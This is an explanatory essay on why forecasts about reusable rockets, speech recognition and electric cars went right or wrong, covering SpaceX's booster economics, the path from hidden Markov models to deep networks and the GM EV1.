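Rival companies doubted that it would. At a 2013 symposium in Singapore, someone asked Richard Bowles of Arianespace, which sells launches on Europe's Ariane rockets, how it would compete with the $15 million launches that SpaceX was promising. Bowles said that SpaceX "primarily seems to be selling a dream" and called a $15 million launch "a bit of a dream". He added, "They're not supermen, so whatever they can do we can do", as Zavia recounts in *12 Years After Mocking SpaceX’s Reusable Rocket ‘Dream’*.

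Part of this doubt went back to the Shuttle. In a talk translated by Satellite Observation (2018), the launcher director at CNES, the French space agency, said that reuse already had an extremely bad image there in 1985. Europe had built its Ariane business on the Shuttle's failure to become cheap.

The American company United Launch Alliance (ULA), which makes the Atlas V, had a more specific objection. In April 2016, days after the first landing on a ship, its chief executive, Tory Bruno, told a conference that a company would have to reuse a booster about ten times to break even and about fifteen times to make the effort worthwhile, FlightGlobal reported. Even if reuse were free, he said, it would cut the price by only 25–30%.

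The figure of ten matches an analysis by George Sowers of ULA, who had published a "reuse index" in 2015. The index is the cost per kilogram on the reusable rocket divided by the cost per kilogram on the same rocket when it is thrown away, so reuse pays if the index is below 1. Ragab and colleagues list its terms, which combine like this:

I = (1/p) × [(1 − k) + k × (F/n × (1 + h) + s)]

Here p is the share of the original payload that the reusable version can carry, k is the booster's share of the launch cost, and n is the number of times each booster flies. F is the factor by which a booster's cost rises when the factory builds fewer of them. Both h and s are fractions of a booster's cost, with h covering reusable recovery equipment, such as legs, and s covering recovery and refurbishment after each flight.

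With ULA's inputs, landing on a ship took ten uses to break even, mainly because it reduced the payload by 30%. Flying back to the launch site never broke even. ULA preferred to detach and recover only the engines, which would descend behind an inflatable heat shield and under a parachute until a helicopter caught them. It expected this method to break even after two uses.

A simpler version makes it easier to see where the numbers come from. Ignore F and h, and let r be the cost of recovery and refurbishment as a share of the whole launch. If a throwaway launch costs 1, a reusable one costs (1 − k) + k/n + r and carries p times the payload. The cost per kilogram is the same for both when

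n = k/(p + k − 1 − r)

| Booster share k | Payload kept p | Recovery cost r | Flights to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Never |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| 0.45 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

In 2020, Musk disputed ULA's figure of ten flights to break even. According to Inverse's *SpaceX*, he wrote that reuse reduced the Falcon 9's payload by less than 40% and that recovery and refurbishment cost less than 10%, "so you’re roughly even with 2 flights, definitely ahead with 3." Two years earlier, he had put the booster at about 60% of the total cost. With that share and the full 40% and 10%, breaking even takes six flights, so Musk's claim holds only if the payload loss is well under 40%. At a loss of 25%, it takes 2.4 flights. ULA's figure roughly matches a payload loss of 30% and a booster that makes up only 45% of the cost.

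Both sides' arithmetic could therefore have been correct. The divisor in the formula is a small difference between larger numbers, so a modest disagreement about the inputs can change the answer from two flights to ten, or to never. Outsiders didn't know the inputs, because neither company published its costs in detail.

The last row of the table may be the most important. Many satellites weigh less than a Falcon 9 can lift, and their owners pay per launch, not per kilogram. If the rocket can still lift the satellite while keeping enough fuel to land, the lost payload capacity costs nothing, and reuse pays off by the second flight. *Vulcan Reuse*, a 2020 paper from ULA and NASA by Reed, Holguin and colleagues, argues that this is the only case in which reuse pays off. It also notes that Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, is such a case, because its satellites filled the space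 in the nose cone before they reached the rocket's weight limit.

### Why the number of launches decided the matter

A booster that breaks even on its sixth flight doesn't help a company that rarely launches, as Alain Charmeau, the head of Ariane's manufacturer ArianeGroup, argued in 2018. With ten launches a year and a rocket that could fly ten times, "we would build exactly one rocket per year," he said. "I cannot tell my teams: 'Goodbye, see you next year!'" He thought reuse would need about 30 launches a year to justify the investment, according to *Ariane chief seems frustrated with SpaceX for driving down launch costs*.

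A manager can have a sound reason to reject a better rocket that would leave the factory idle, because an idle factory still costs money and workers who build one rocket a year lose their skill. The F in ULA's formula represents this effect. Space Business Blog (2012) had raised the same worry about SpaceX, calculating that one launch a month would require only about one new reusable Falcon a year. Charmeau's successor, André-Hubert Roussel, said that ArianeGroup wouldn't adopt reuse even if it already had the technology, as de Selding reported in *ArianeGroup*.

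Musk agreed that the savings from reuse depend on the flight rate. He told Simberg (2012) that full reuse could in theory make launches a hundred times cheaper, but that this "requires a very high flight rate", and that at a low rate the saving would be around 50%. The disagreement was about whether there would ever be enough launches.

SpaceX created most of them itself. In 2019 it began launching Starlink satellites in batches of about 60, and in 2020 they were on more than half of its flights. Outside customers bought only about a dozen launches that year, far below Charmeau's 30. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, shows how far this went:

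| Year | Launches for customers | SpaceX's own launches |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 33 | 63 |
| 2024 | 45 | 89 |
| 2025 | 43 | 122 |

Launches for outside customers alone passed Charmeau's threshold in 2023, six years after SpaceX began reusing boosters. Some of that demand arose because Russia had withdrawn its rockets from the western market and Europe went a year without one of its own. Without Starlink, the Falcon 9 might well have spent its first years of reuse in the position Charmeau described.

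Starlink also let SpaceX fly a booster for the twentieth or thirtieth time without needing a customer's approval, because the satellites on board were its own. Customers can be cautious about old boosters, and some government contracts rule out any that have flown more than five times, according to 快科技's *35次！SpaceX猎鹰9号火箭复用新纪录* (2026).

The factory also stayed busy. SpaceX reuses the booster and the nose cone but throws away the upper stage, so each launch needs a new one. In 2025 it flew 157 of its 165 missions on used boosters, so it needed only eight new boosters but 165 new upper stages. Charmeau's example assumed that the whole rocket would be reused.

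A cautious observer could have been confident that boosters would land while remaining quite unsure whether reuse would pay. Musk announced the Starlink satellite network in January 2015, before the first landing, but the same kind of plan had bankrupted Iridium in the 1990s. Starlink had to attract millions of household subscribers, and nobody in 2015 could have predicted from a rocket's test record that it would. It had 10.3 million by March 2026.

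### What a launch costs and what customers pay

Reuse has reduced SpaceX's costs much more clearly than its prices. In 2020 Musk put the cost of one additional Falcon 9 launch at $15 million in the best case, including about $1 million to refurbish the booster. Christopher Couluris, a SpaceX manager, gave a figure of $28 million "with everything". Both figures come from the company. Kasaboski, Baugh and Taylor (2026) conclude in *SpaceX IPO* that the prospectus leaves the cost structure of the launch business unresolved.

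The advertised price of a Falcon 9 launch was $61.2 million in 2017, and analysts expected reuse to lower it by about 20%, according to Morris (2017). The price instead rose to $67 million in 2022, $70 million in 2025 and $74 million in 2026, as listed in Developments Today's *SpaceX Launches 29 More Starlink Satellites* (2026). US consumer prices rose by about a third between 2017 and 2026, so the launch price fell by roughly a tenth after inflation.

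SpaceX had little reason to charge less. Musk said in 2017 that "the price savings can’t be as much as the cost savings" because the company first had to recover its development costs. Its rivals were also more expensive, with an Atlas V mission typically costing over $160 million.

Bowles was therefore right about the $15 million launch, at least for customers. SpaceX itself may be paying about that much, which mainly benefits Starlink. When the company launches its own satellites, it books no launch revenue and adds the launch cost to the value of the satellites. The blog Live in the Future warns against dividing the launch division's 2025 revenue of $4.1 billion by all of that year's launches. The result, $24 million per launch, is misleadingly low because most of the flights brought in no revenue. The division lost $657 million that year, but only after spending $3 billion on developing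 a new rocket. Starlink and the company's other satellite services made an operating profit of $4.4 billion.

Most of the fall in launch prices per kilogram came from building a cheaper rocket, before SpaceX began reusing boosters. The company's prospectus compares $2,700 per kilogram on the Falcon 9 with an average of $18,500 before it, as Rubi shows in *The SpaceX Filing in 18 charts*. The $2,700 figure matches a price of $62 million divided by 22.8 tonnes, a payload the Falcon 9 can lift only if it doesn't recover the booster. SpaceX was already advertising launches for $54 million in 2012, three years before it landed a booster.

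### Reuse in 2026

The reusable booster is now in ordinary use. In 2025 the Falcon 9 flew every 2.2 days on average and delivered every payload, according to Space Daily's *We tend to think reusable rockets are still experimental* (2026). On 25 August 2026 a booster completed its 37th launch and landing (24/7 Wall St., *SpaceX Falcon 9 booster completes its 37th flight and landing*, 2026). *SpaceX Just Proved Rocket Reuse Works Better Than Anyone Expected* (Mogg, 2026) reported that this was still the record in October. SpaceX designed this version of the booster to fly ten times without major refurbishment, so 37 flights is far past both that goal and ULA's break-even point.

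Dexter (2026) reports in *Одна ракета — 37 запусков* that the 37th flight was also the Falcon 9's 100th launch of the year. At that pace the total for 2026 would be about 155, slightly fewer than in 2025. SpaceX expects Falcon 9 launches to decline as it moves to its next rocket.

SpaceX succeeded in reusing the Falcon 9, but in a more limited form than Musk had forecast. In 2017 he was fairly confident that SpaceX would reuse the upper stage by late 2018, and he expected boosters to fly again within 24 hours by the same year. SpaceX dropped the plan for the upper stage, and by 2025 its fastest booster turnaround was about nine days.

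Other companies have taken about a decade to follow. Blue Origin landed its New Shepard rocket a month before SpaceX's first success, but New Shepard only goes straight up to the edge of space and back. The company first landed the booster of an orbital rocket, New Glenn, in November 2025. In China, LandSpace reached orbit with its Zhuque-3 the following month but lost the booster while trying to land it, and a state-built Long March 12A did the same three weeks later.

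The head of the European Space Agency now says that Europe has to "really catch up", according to AFP's *Europe needs reusable rockets to catch Musk's SpaceX* (2025). An ArianeGroup subsidiary plans its first booster landing for 2028. Bowles said that Arianespace could do whatever SpaceX could do. That may prove true, but Arianespace would be at least twelve years behind.

With Starship, its next rocket, SpaceX is attempting the older and harder goal of recovering the whole vehicle. Mechanical arms on the launch tower are meant to catch both stages. SpaceX first caught a booster in October 2024 and reflew one in May 2025. The upper stage has to survive re-entry from orbital speed, as the Shuttle did. According to Fortune (2026), Starship released satellites during a test flight in late July 2026, and Musk said in early August that SpaceX would try to catch both stages at the end of that month.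 Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026) reports that the prospectus lists Starship delays first among its risks.

SpaceX's target for Starship works out at about $185 per kilogram. In *Starship's path to reusability looks murky after SpaceX's S-1* (2026), the satellite analyst Tim Farrar estimates that a launch could cost as much as $100 million if the upper stage is not reusable, or $1,000 per kilogram with a full 100-tonne load. Both figures are estimates of SpaceX's own costs, and judging by the Falcon 9's price list, customers could wait a long time to see much of the saving.

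## Speech recognition, from the 1969 attack to everyday use

In 1969 John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories, the American telephone company's research arm, published a letter attacking the field of speech recognition. He wrote that it attracted money the way schemes for "turning water into gasoline" or extracting gold from the sea did. Sponsors took Pierce seriously. He had supervised the team that developed the transistor, and in 1966 a committee he chaired had persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation, according to Liberman's *Fred Jelinek* (2010). Speech recognition had also missed a predicted date. In 1960 the computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider had expected significant results by 1965, according to an article in *Communications of the ACM*.

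Pierce's main technical argument was that people catch some of the sounds in speech and guess the rest from what they know about the language and the subject, rather than recognising speech word by word. *Whither Speech Recognition?* (古井, 2015) summarises the argument with the example of a noisy train, where native speakers can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner can't. Pierce concluded that a machine able to type whatever anyone said would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of English. He also complained that each project was "an experience, not an experiment", because engineers kept building elaborate systems that failed for obscure reasons.

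Bell Labs stopped its research and resumed it only some years later, under Itakura, a researcher on loan from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Most other American companies and universities left the field or worked only on recognizing small vocabularies of isolated words spoken by one person.

John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, drafted a reply in November 1969. He wrote that he was answering more because of Pierce's influence over research funding than because of his arguments. He accepted that transcribing ordinary conversation often requires understanding it. But he argued that nobody yet knew how far a program could get with sound and grammar alone, and that a computer taking commands has an easier task because it can determine which commands would make sense at that moment. Speech could also be much faster than typing, since most people talk four to ten times as fast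 as they type.

Pierce and McCarthy largely agreed about the state of speech recognition. Pierce put it at about 95% accuracy with small vocabularies and few speakers, and saw no economic use for it. McCarthy gave the same figure for a 100-word vocabulary and agreed that it wasn't good enough. He thought computers ten times as powerful, and programs that displayed the words they had recognized, might make speech recognition useful for limited jobs such as controlling a computer.

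### How hidden Markov models turn sound into words

Fred Jelinek, an information theorist who joined IBM in 1972, treated recognition as a guessing problem that a machine could solve without understanding anything. Given a recording A, the computer looks for the sequence of words W with the highest value of

P(W) × P(A | W)

P(W) is the probability that someone would say those words at all. P(A | W) is the probability that those words, if spoken, would sound like the recording.

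A hidden Markov model supplies the second number. The computer cuts the recording into slices of about a hundredth of a second and measures how much energy each slice has at different pitches. The model represents a word as a chain of sounds, and each sound as a short chain of states. From one slice to the next, the speaker either stays in the same state or moves on, with probabilities the computer has estimated from transcribed recordings. A slow speaker stays in a state for more slices. Each state has its own range of likely measurements, so the computer can calculate how well any chain of states fits the recording.

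Engineers call the states hidden because the computer observes only the sounds they produce. In *Rest in Peas*, a forum post about an essay of the same name, kmaclean (2010) reports that Jeff Foley, who worked for the dictation company Nuance, compared this to following a baseball game from outside the stadium by listening to the crowd.

The first number, P(W), comes from counting how often words follow one another in large amounts of text. Suppose "wreck a nice beach" fits a recording twice as well as "recognize speech", but people say "recognize speech" 1,000 times as often. The computer multiplies the two numbers for each phrase and picks "recognize speech", which scores 500 times higher. The counts stand in for some of the knowledge that Pierce thought a machine would need.

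IBM's group also had an answer to Pierce's complaint about experiments. It compared methods on fixed sets of recordings, with a score that a computer could calculate automatically. The standard score is the word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Here S, D and I are the numbers of words that the computer substituted, deleted and inserted, and N is the number of words spoken. In 1986 Charles Wayne, who was starting a new speech programme at the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, made rival laboratories compete on shared tests of this kind. Many researchers complained that the frequent tests made them feel as if they were back in kindergarten. But Liberman credits the tests with proving gradual progress, which justified stable funding for decades before the field had a hugely popular product.

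### Dictation software and the usability threshold

Two companies that began in 1982, Kurzweil Applied Intelligence and Dragon Systems, turned this research into dictation software. By 1985 Kurzweil's program could recognise about 1,000 words, but only if the user paused after each one. Its vocabulary reached 20,000 words in 1987, and in 1997 Dragon released NaturallySpeaking, which accepted continuous speech (Fortner, 2010, *Rest in Peas*).

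NaturallySpeaking was good enough for some people. *Naturally speaking* (Morris, 2000), a doctor's letter to a medical journal, describes training the program by reading to it for 30 minutes. Once Morris learned to enunciate clearly, the program made no more errors than the office transcriptionist. But when he dictated "This is a test to see how fast I can speak to it" at top speed, it typed "This is the testicles of the CIA."

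Demonstrations could make the software look more capable than it was, because a program that had adapted to one careful speaker could fail completely with the next. The article in Communications of the ACM describes an industry leader whose words appeared instantly on his screen and who predicted that keyboards would hardly matter in a couple of years. When a visitor then muttered something about the weather, the screen filled with letters that did not resemble English.

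Even for the right speaker, a modest error rate leaves at least one mistake in most sentences. If errors are independent and the word error rate is e, the chance of getting all n words in a sentence right is (1 − e)^n.

| Word error rate | 20-word sentence comes out perfect | 5-word command comes out perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 33% |
| 10% | 12% | 59% |
| 5% | 36% | 77% |
| 2% | 67% | 90% |

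Cutting the word error rate from 20% to 10% halves the number of errors, but someone dictating a letter still has to fix almost every sentence. When the rate falls from 5% to 2%, most sentences need no correction. Dictation therefore needs an error rate in the low single digits before people can stop checking it, while short commands become useful at much higher error rates.

In practice errors cluster rather than occurring independently. They are more common in noisy stretches and around unfamiliar names, and one wrong word makes the program more likely to get its neighbours wrong. For the same average error rate, clustering leaves more sentences perfect. For example, if the program gets 1% of words wrong for half of all speakers and 9% for the other half, the average is 5%, but about 48% of 20-word sentences come out perfect instead of 36%. The formula also ignores inserted words and counts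 every mistake equally, although writing "is" for "was" usually matters less than getting a drug's name wrong.

Correction time also matters. Suppose someone speaks at 150 words a minute, types at 40, and needs six seconds to fix each error. Typing a 20-word sentence takes 30 seconds. Dictating it takes 8 seconds plus corrections, so at 20% errors the total is 32 seconds and the software saves no time. At 5% the total is 14 seconds, which helps a slow typist a lot but barely helps someone who types 80 words a minute. These figures are assumptions, but they suggest why dictation software found paying users among doctors, who were used to dictating, and people who couldn't type, while most office workers kept typing.

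### Five surveys of speech researchers

In 1997 the organisers of a speech recognition workshop asked attendees when twelve statements would come true. One was that more than half of new PCs would come with dictation, and another was that software would be as accurate as an average human transcriber. Later workshops repeated the questions every six years. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) gives the combined results for the original twelve statements. The last column below adds the slope, which is how far the expected date moved for each year that passed.

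| Survey | Respondents | Median date | Years ahead | "Never" answers | Slope since previous survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 81 | 2010 | 13 | 17% | n/a |
| 2003 | 105 | 2020 | 17 | 22% | 1.7 |
| 2009 | 127 | 2028 | 19 | 28% | 1.3 |
| 2015 | 61 | 2025 | 10 | 17% | −0.5 |
| 2021 | 21 | 2030 | 9 | 2% | 0.8 |

Between 1997 and 2009 the median forecast date moved back 18 years, or 1.5 years per year, faster than the one year per year of a goal that is "always 30 years away". Over the next 12 years it moved by only two years, or about 0.2 years per year. Both the number of years ahead and the share of "never" answers peaked in 2009, just two years before the method that ended the stagnation produced its best-known early result. Forecasts for reusable rockets had also been receding shortly before the first Falcon 9 landing.

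The 1997 respondents were so pessimistic that the workshop agreed not to publish the results, for fear of how funding agencies would react. Those results came out in 2005, together with the ones from 2003, so an outsider could not have calculated the first slope before then. Experience in the field didn't help either, since in 2009 Moore and Marxer found no correlation between how long people had worked on speech and how optimistic they were.

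The samples are small, especially in 2021, when 21 people answered, and different people attended each workshop. The slope of 0.8 for the last interval is therefore weak evidence that the dates had started to recede again. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, Moore and Marxer's earlier paper on the first four surveys, also warns that some answers may have been whimsical. At least one respondent in 2009 predicted human-level transcription for the year 5000.

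Two of the twelve statements are odd. One is that there will be no more need for speech research, and the other is that talking to computers will make so many people hoarse that they buy keyboards instead. These two account for about half of the "never" answers in 2009, but they only partly explain that year's peak. Without them, the average share of "never" answers still rises from 8% in 1997 to 13% and then to 17% in 2009, before falling to 8% in 2015 and almost nothing in 2021.

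Responses to other statements depended on demand as well as accuracy. In 1997 the median respondent expected booking flights by voice over the telephone to be the norm by 2007. By 2015 the median date had moved to 2032, and 41% said it would never happen. Respondents pointed out that booking on a website was easier, which fits Brooks's warning that people may not want a technology that works. Part of the delay in the forecast therefore reflected competition from the web rather than worse speech recognition.

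In 2003 and 2009, respondents also predicted when most recognisers would no longer use hidden Markov models at all. The median prediction in 2009 was 2033, and 29% said never. Even more, 35%, said recognisers would never stop using counts of short word sequences. By 2021 nobody chose "never" for either question. The researchers had been pessimistic about the goals partly because so many expected to keep using the same tools.

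### The obituary of May 2010

In *Rest in Peas*, an essay from early May 2010, Robert Fortner declared that speech recognition had died without anyone noticing. He wrote that accuracy had stopped improving in 2001 at about 80%, compared with up to 98% for people, and that researchers who checked in 2006 found no change. More text and faster computers no longer helped. The government institute that ran the benchmarks had stopped testing conversational speech, and DARPA had moved its money elsewhere. Microsoft had kept going longer, but according to Fortner none of its speech group's projects at the time aimed at human-level recognition.

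The essay also revived Pierce's 1969 argument. Fortner thought computers would need to understand language before they could transcribe it, because sound didn't carry enough information, even with statistics from a trillion words of text. Leading researchers seemed to agree. In 2009 several had proposed studying how the brain processes speech and building recognisers on the same principles.

People in the industry objected that 80% was roughly the accuracy for recorded conversations between people who were not trying to help a machine, not for speech recognition in general. In his comment, reported by kmaclean, Foley pointed out that dictation software did far better, with a known speaker and a microphone close to the mouth. Roberto Pieraccini, the technology chief of a company that built telephone voice systems, wrote in Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet* that well-tuned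 systems for narrow tasks were right more than 90% of the time. Hundreds of thousands of people already used them to check flights or manage bank accounts. He agreed that DARPA had cut some projects in 2001, but explained that the agency had switched to translating foreign speech and text after the September 11 attacks.

Gizmodo's *Speech Recognition Isn't Dead* accepted that dictation on desktop computers was declining but argued that Fortner had overlooked mobile phones. Android phones already had voice input, and Dragon's dictation app was popular on the iPhone. Users need less accuracy on a phone because they mostly want to say a few words and typing on one is slow.

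The critics were right about the market, but they did not refute Fortner's central observation that progress on conversational speech had stalled on the standard benchmark. None of them named a method that would restart it. Pieraccini came closest, predicting that "some smart kid from a university" would find a better recipe. In May 2010, measured performance was flat and well short of the threshold, though the imperfect technology already supported a small, growing business.

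### The result that broke the plateau

In 2011 Seide, Li and Yu at Microsoft, the company that Fortner thought had given up, reduced the word error rate on a benchmark of telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%, which removed about a third of the errors (*Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, 2011). The 27.4% is not comparable with Fortner's 20%, because the recordings were different and the test allowed only a single pass without adapting to each speaker. But the old and new systems were run on the same test, so the improvement was real.

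The new system still used hidden Markov models. In the old version, a mixture of bell curves described the range of measurements each state was likely to produce. The Microsoft researchers replaced the bell curves with a deep neural network, a program with many layers of adjustable connections, which estimated the probability of each state from the sound. A deep network can learn from examples many of the complicated sound patterns that bell curves capture only with a lot of hand-designed preparation.

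Researchers were already using neural networks for speech before 2011. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) note in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* that the basic structures of the networks they used had been known for a long time but had only recently become the best available.

The first was training methods. Deep networks had been hard to train because the corrections calculated at the output tend to fade as they pass back through the layers. Seide and colleagues began by training the layers one at a time to find patterns in unlabelled sound, which gave the whole network a better starting point. Later researchers found simpler ways to train even deeper networks, such as adding shortcuts that carry a signal past several layers.

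Graphics processors were the second missing component. Training a network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and these chips, designed to draw video games, do thousands of those multiplications at once. In the IBM paper *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) took about two weeks to train each main network on a single graphics card. The chips came from another industry, where gamers had paid for most of their development.

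The third was data. IBM trained some of its networks twice, once on 300 hours of telephone conversations and once on about 2,000. The extra data lowered the best design's error rate from 11.4% to 9.2%. Fortner had been right in 2010 that adding data no longer helped the old models much, but it helped the new ones more.

An outsider in 2010 could have known that graphics chips were getting faster and that large collections of recorded speech existed, but it was much harder to know that together they would revive a method most of the field had passed over. According to the surveys, even researchers who had spent their careers on speech recognition did not foresee this in 2009.

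Phones and speakers then brought speech recognition into homes. Apple launched its voice assistant Siri in 2011, and Amazon followed with the Echo speaker. Moore and Marxer suggest that Siri and deep learning restored researchers' confidence by 2015. By 2021 researchers regarded voice recognition in the home as a reality. The median survey respondent in 1997 had expected this in 2007.

### How accurate are people?

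In 2016 Microsoft announced that its system had matched professional transcribers on telephone conversations. The test had two parts. In Switchboard, strangers discuss an assigned topic, and in CallHome, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. Researchers often quoted a human error rate of 4%, but Xiong and colleagues traced that number to a "personal communication" with no data behind it, so they measured human performance themselves. Microsoft sent recordings to a transcription company every week, and one week the researchers included the test without saying so. One person typed each recording and a second corrected it.

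IBM repeated the measurement in 2017 with more effort. Saon and colleagues chose three transcribers for their good past work and had a fourth check the transcripts. They then reported the score of the transcriber who did best on the test.

| | Switchboard (strangers) | CallHome (friends and family) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |
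| IBM's best transcriber | 5.1% | 6.8% |

Neither system had reached human accuracy when measured against IBM's transcriber. The gap was small for conversations between strangers but large for those between friends and family, where IBM called parity "a distant dream". Friends speak more casually and refer to things that outsiders don't know about. The systems had also trained almost entirely on conversations between strangers, and they handled a change of style less well than people did.

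IBM had another explanation for the low error rates on Switchboard, which was that the networks might have memorised the speakers' voices. Apparently by oversight, 36 of the 40 speakers in the test also appeared in the training recordings. Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, checked this for Microsoft's system. It made more errors on the four new speakers, 7.5% compared with 5.9%. But human transcribers, who had not trained on any of these voices, showed nearly the same difference, 7.7% compared with 6.0%, so the four speakers were probably just harder to understand. With so few new speakers, though, the check can't rule out a small effect from memorisation.

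Stolcke and Droppo also pointed out that IBM's transcribers heard whole conversations, while Microsoft's heard separate short segments like those its system received. Context helps most when the speakers share knowledge that a stranger lacks, which may explain why the two human figures for CallHome are so far apart. More effort would lower the human error rate further, and there is no natural stopping point. On a similar set of calls, people who transcribed very carefully disagreed on 4.1% to 4.5% of words, while quick transcriptions differed on 9.6%.

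Microsoft's system can fairly be said to have matched an ordinary commercial transcription service on these recordings, but not the best human transcribers. Its mistakes also resembled human ones. At a conference, Stolcke and Droppo showed visitors pairs of faulty transcripts, and the visitors correctly picked the human one in 188 of 353 tries, or 53%, hardly better than guessing. One mistake typical of the machine was confusing "uh", which people say when they want to keep talking, with "uh-huh", which they say to tell the other person to go on.

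In 2021, five years after Microsoft's announcement, the median researcher in the workshop survey still did not expect software to match an average transcriber until 2030.

### Accuracy and use in 2025 and 2026

People now routinely dictate messages, search by voice and read automatic captions, and companies use speech recognition to transcribe meetings and medical notes. How well it works still depends on who is speaking and where.

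Canary-Qwen, a speech recogniser that the chip maker Nvidia released in July 2025, passes the output of its speech encoder to a language model already trained on large amounts of text. Its word error rate was about 1.6% on clearly read audiobooks and about 10% on recorded meetings. By the earlier formula, 72% of 20-word sentences would be free of errors in an audiobook, but only 12% in a meeting. Pierce had argued that a general dictation machine would need a native speaker's knowledge of language. Designers have moved in that direction by adding language models, but they didn't need to wait for the scientific theory of speech that he thought should come first.

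Meetings are hard to transcribe because people interrupt each other and leave sentences unfinished, and the error rate rises further when the microphone is across the room. According to Language Log's *Canoe schemata nama gary anaconda*, Michael Picheny, who co-wrote IBM's 2017 paper, argued in a 2018 lecture that machines still had a long way to go with noise, accents, speaking styles and unfamiliar subjects. Benchmarks can hide these weaknesses. VentureBeat's *Researchers find high error rates in commercial speech recognition systems* describes a test in which commercial products did significantly worse on new recordings than the best published results would suggest.

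Accuracy can differ widely between groups of speakers, even within one language. In 2020 researchers at Stanford tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Americans. The average word error rate was 19% for white speakers and 35% for Black speakers. Years after the parity announcement, some native speakers of English were therefore still getting results worse than Fortner's plateau. These figures are now out of date, because later systems have learned from far more varied speech.

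Until recently, most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages had no usable speech recogniser. In November 2025 Meta released a system for more than 1,600 of them, including about 500 that, according to Meta, no AI system had transcribed before. Meta reported error rates below 10% for 78% of the languages, but it counted wrong characters instead of wrong words. If character errors were independent, a 10% rate would put at least one error in about 41% of five-letter words. Real errors cluster, so the true share is probably lower, but recognition at close to a 10% character error rate is still far less accurate than the recognition that made dictation useful in English.

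## Electric cars, from the GM EV1 to a mass market

Unlike the reusable booster, the electric car once had a market and lost it. American manufacturers built 4,192 cars in 1900, of which 1,681 ran on steam, 1,575 on electricity and 936 on petrol. An electric car started with a switch, while a petrol car needed a hand crank that could break the driver's wrist. The electric car's short range hardly mattered because few roads outside the cities were fit for long trips.

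Petrol cars then improved faster. Texas oil made fuel cheap, the electric starter began to replace the crank in 1912, and the price of Henry Ford's Model T fell from $850 in 1908 to under $300 in the mid-1920s. Thomas Edison put a nickel–iron car battery on sale in the early 1900s, withdrew it because the cells leaked, and took until 1909 to fix it. By the 1930s electric cars had almost vanished from American roads.

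Smog, and later the oil shortages of the 1970s, revived interest in electric cars. In the 1960s General Motors (GM) built an experimental electric car with silver–zinc batteries, which were very expensive and wore out after about 100 charges. In 1976 Congress overrode a presidential veto to fund electric-car research. A Florida company sold a little over 2,000 CitiCars, two-seaters that could travel about 65 kilometres on lead–acid batteries. In 1979 GM announced a zinc–nickel battery and said it expected to sell electric cars by the mid-1980s, but it did not do so.

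### California's mandate and the EV1

In January 1990 GM showed a much better electric car, the Impact, and a few months later promised to produce it. That September California's air regulator adopted a rule requiring the seven largest carmakers to offer zero-emission cars, which in practice meant battery cars. These had to make up 2% of the cars the companies offered in the state in 1998, 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003.

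The Impact became the EV1. GM built 1,117 of them between 1996 and 1999 and leased them to drivers, mostly in California and Arizona, for roughly $400 to $550 a month. It never offered them for sale. The later cars came with a choice of two batteries:

| Battery | Energy stored | Official range in 1999 | Range under later test rules | Weight of car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead–acid | up to 18.7 kWh | 126 km | 89 km | 1,400 kg |
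| Nickel–metal hydride | 26.4 kWh | 229 km | 169 km | 1,319 kg |

The EV1's first lead–acid battery pack held 16.5 kilowatt-hours (kWh), about as much energy as two litres of petrol. One kWh is the energy a one-kilowatt heater uses in an hour. The pack weighed about 530 kilograms, more than a third of the car's weight. Electric motors waste far less energy than petrol engines, but a full charge still took the car only about as far as an economical petrol car goes on six or seven litres.

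GM later put the cost of the whole programme at more than $1 billion, or about $900,000 for each car it built. Toyota leased or sold 1,484 electric RAV4s, and Honda built about 300 of its EV Plus.

In 1996 California's regulator dropped the quotas for 1998 and 2001, and in return the carmakers agreed to put a few thousand electric cars on the road as a demonstration. GM and others later sued over a revised version of the rule. In 2003 the regulator let carmakers meet the rule mostly with hybrids, very clean petrol cars and a few fuel-cell cars. GM closed the EV1 programme, took the cars back as their leases ended and crushed most of them. It disabled about 40 others and gave them to museums and universities.

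### Why the EV1 ended

GM blamed a lack of customers, saying that 5,000 people had expressed interest in an EV1 but only 50 of them had signed a lease. Drivers said that there were waiting lists and that GM did little to sell the car. In 2005 a group of drivers offered $1.9 million for the last 78 EV1s. GM refused, saying that it could no longer supply parts or guarantee repairs. The offer shows that some people loved the car, but it was too small to show that a mass market existed.

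In a 2006 documentary, the film-maker Chris Paine blamed carmakers, oil companies, regulators and buyers, among others, for the end of the EV1, but not its batteries. Other critics pointed to patents. GM sold its controlling share of the venture that made its nickel–metal hydride batteries to the oil company Texaco, and these critics allege that the new owners used the patents to keep large batteries of this type off the market. But GM stopped building EV1s in 1999, before the sale, so the patents can't explain that decision, though they may have discouraged later attempts.

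French carmakers faced no Californian quota and had no reason to fight one, but their electric car sales stayed low too. From 1995 Peugeot and Citroën sold about 10,000 electric cars and vans with nickel–cadmium batteries, mostly to fleets. Industry resistance therefore doesn't explain why no carmaker anywhere found a large market, though it may explain why GM destroyed working cars. California's weaker rules mainly explain the timing, since carmakers had built electric cars for the state because it required them, and they stopped when it no longer did.

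The batteries were durable but too heavy and expensive. Almost 500 of Toyota's electric RAV4s were still running in 2012. When Toyota briefly sold the car to the public in 2002, it charged $42,000 before incentives, more than twice the price of the petrol version.

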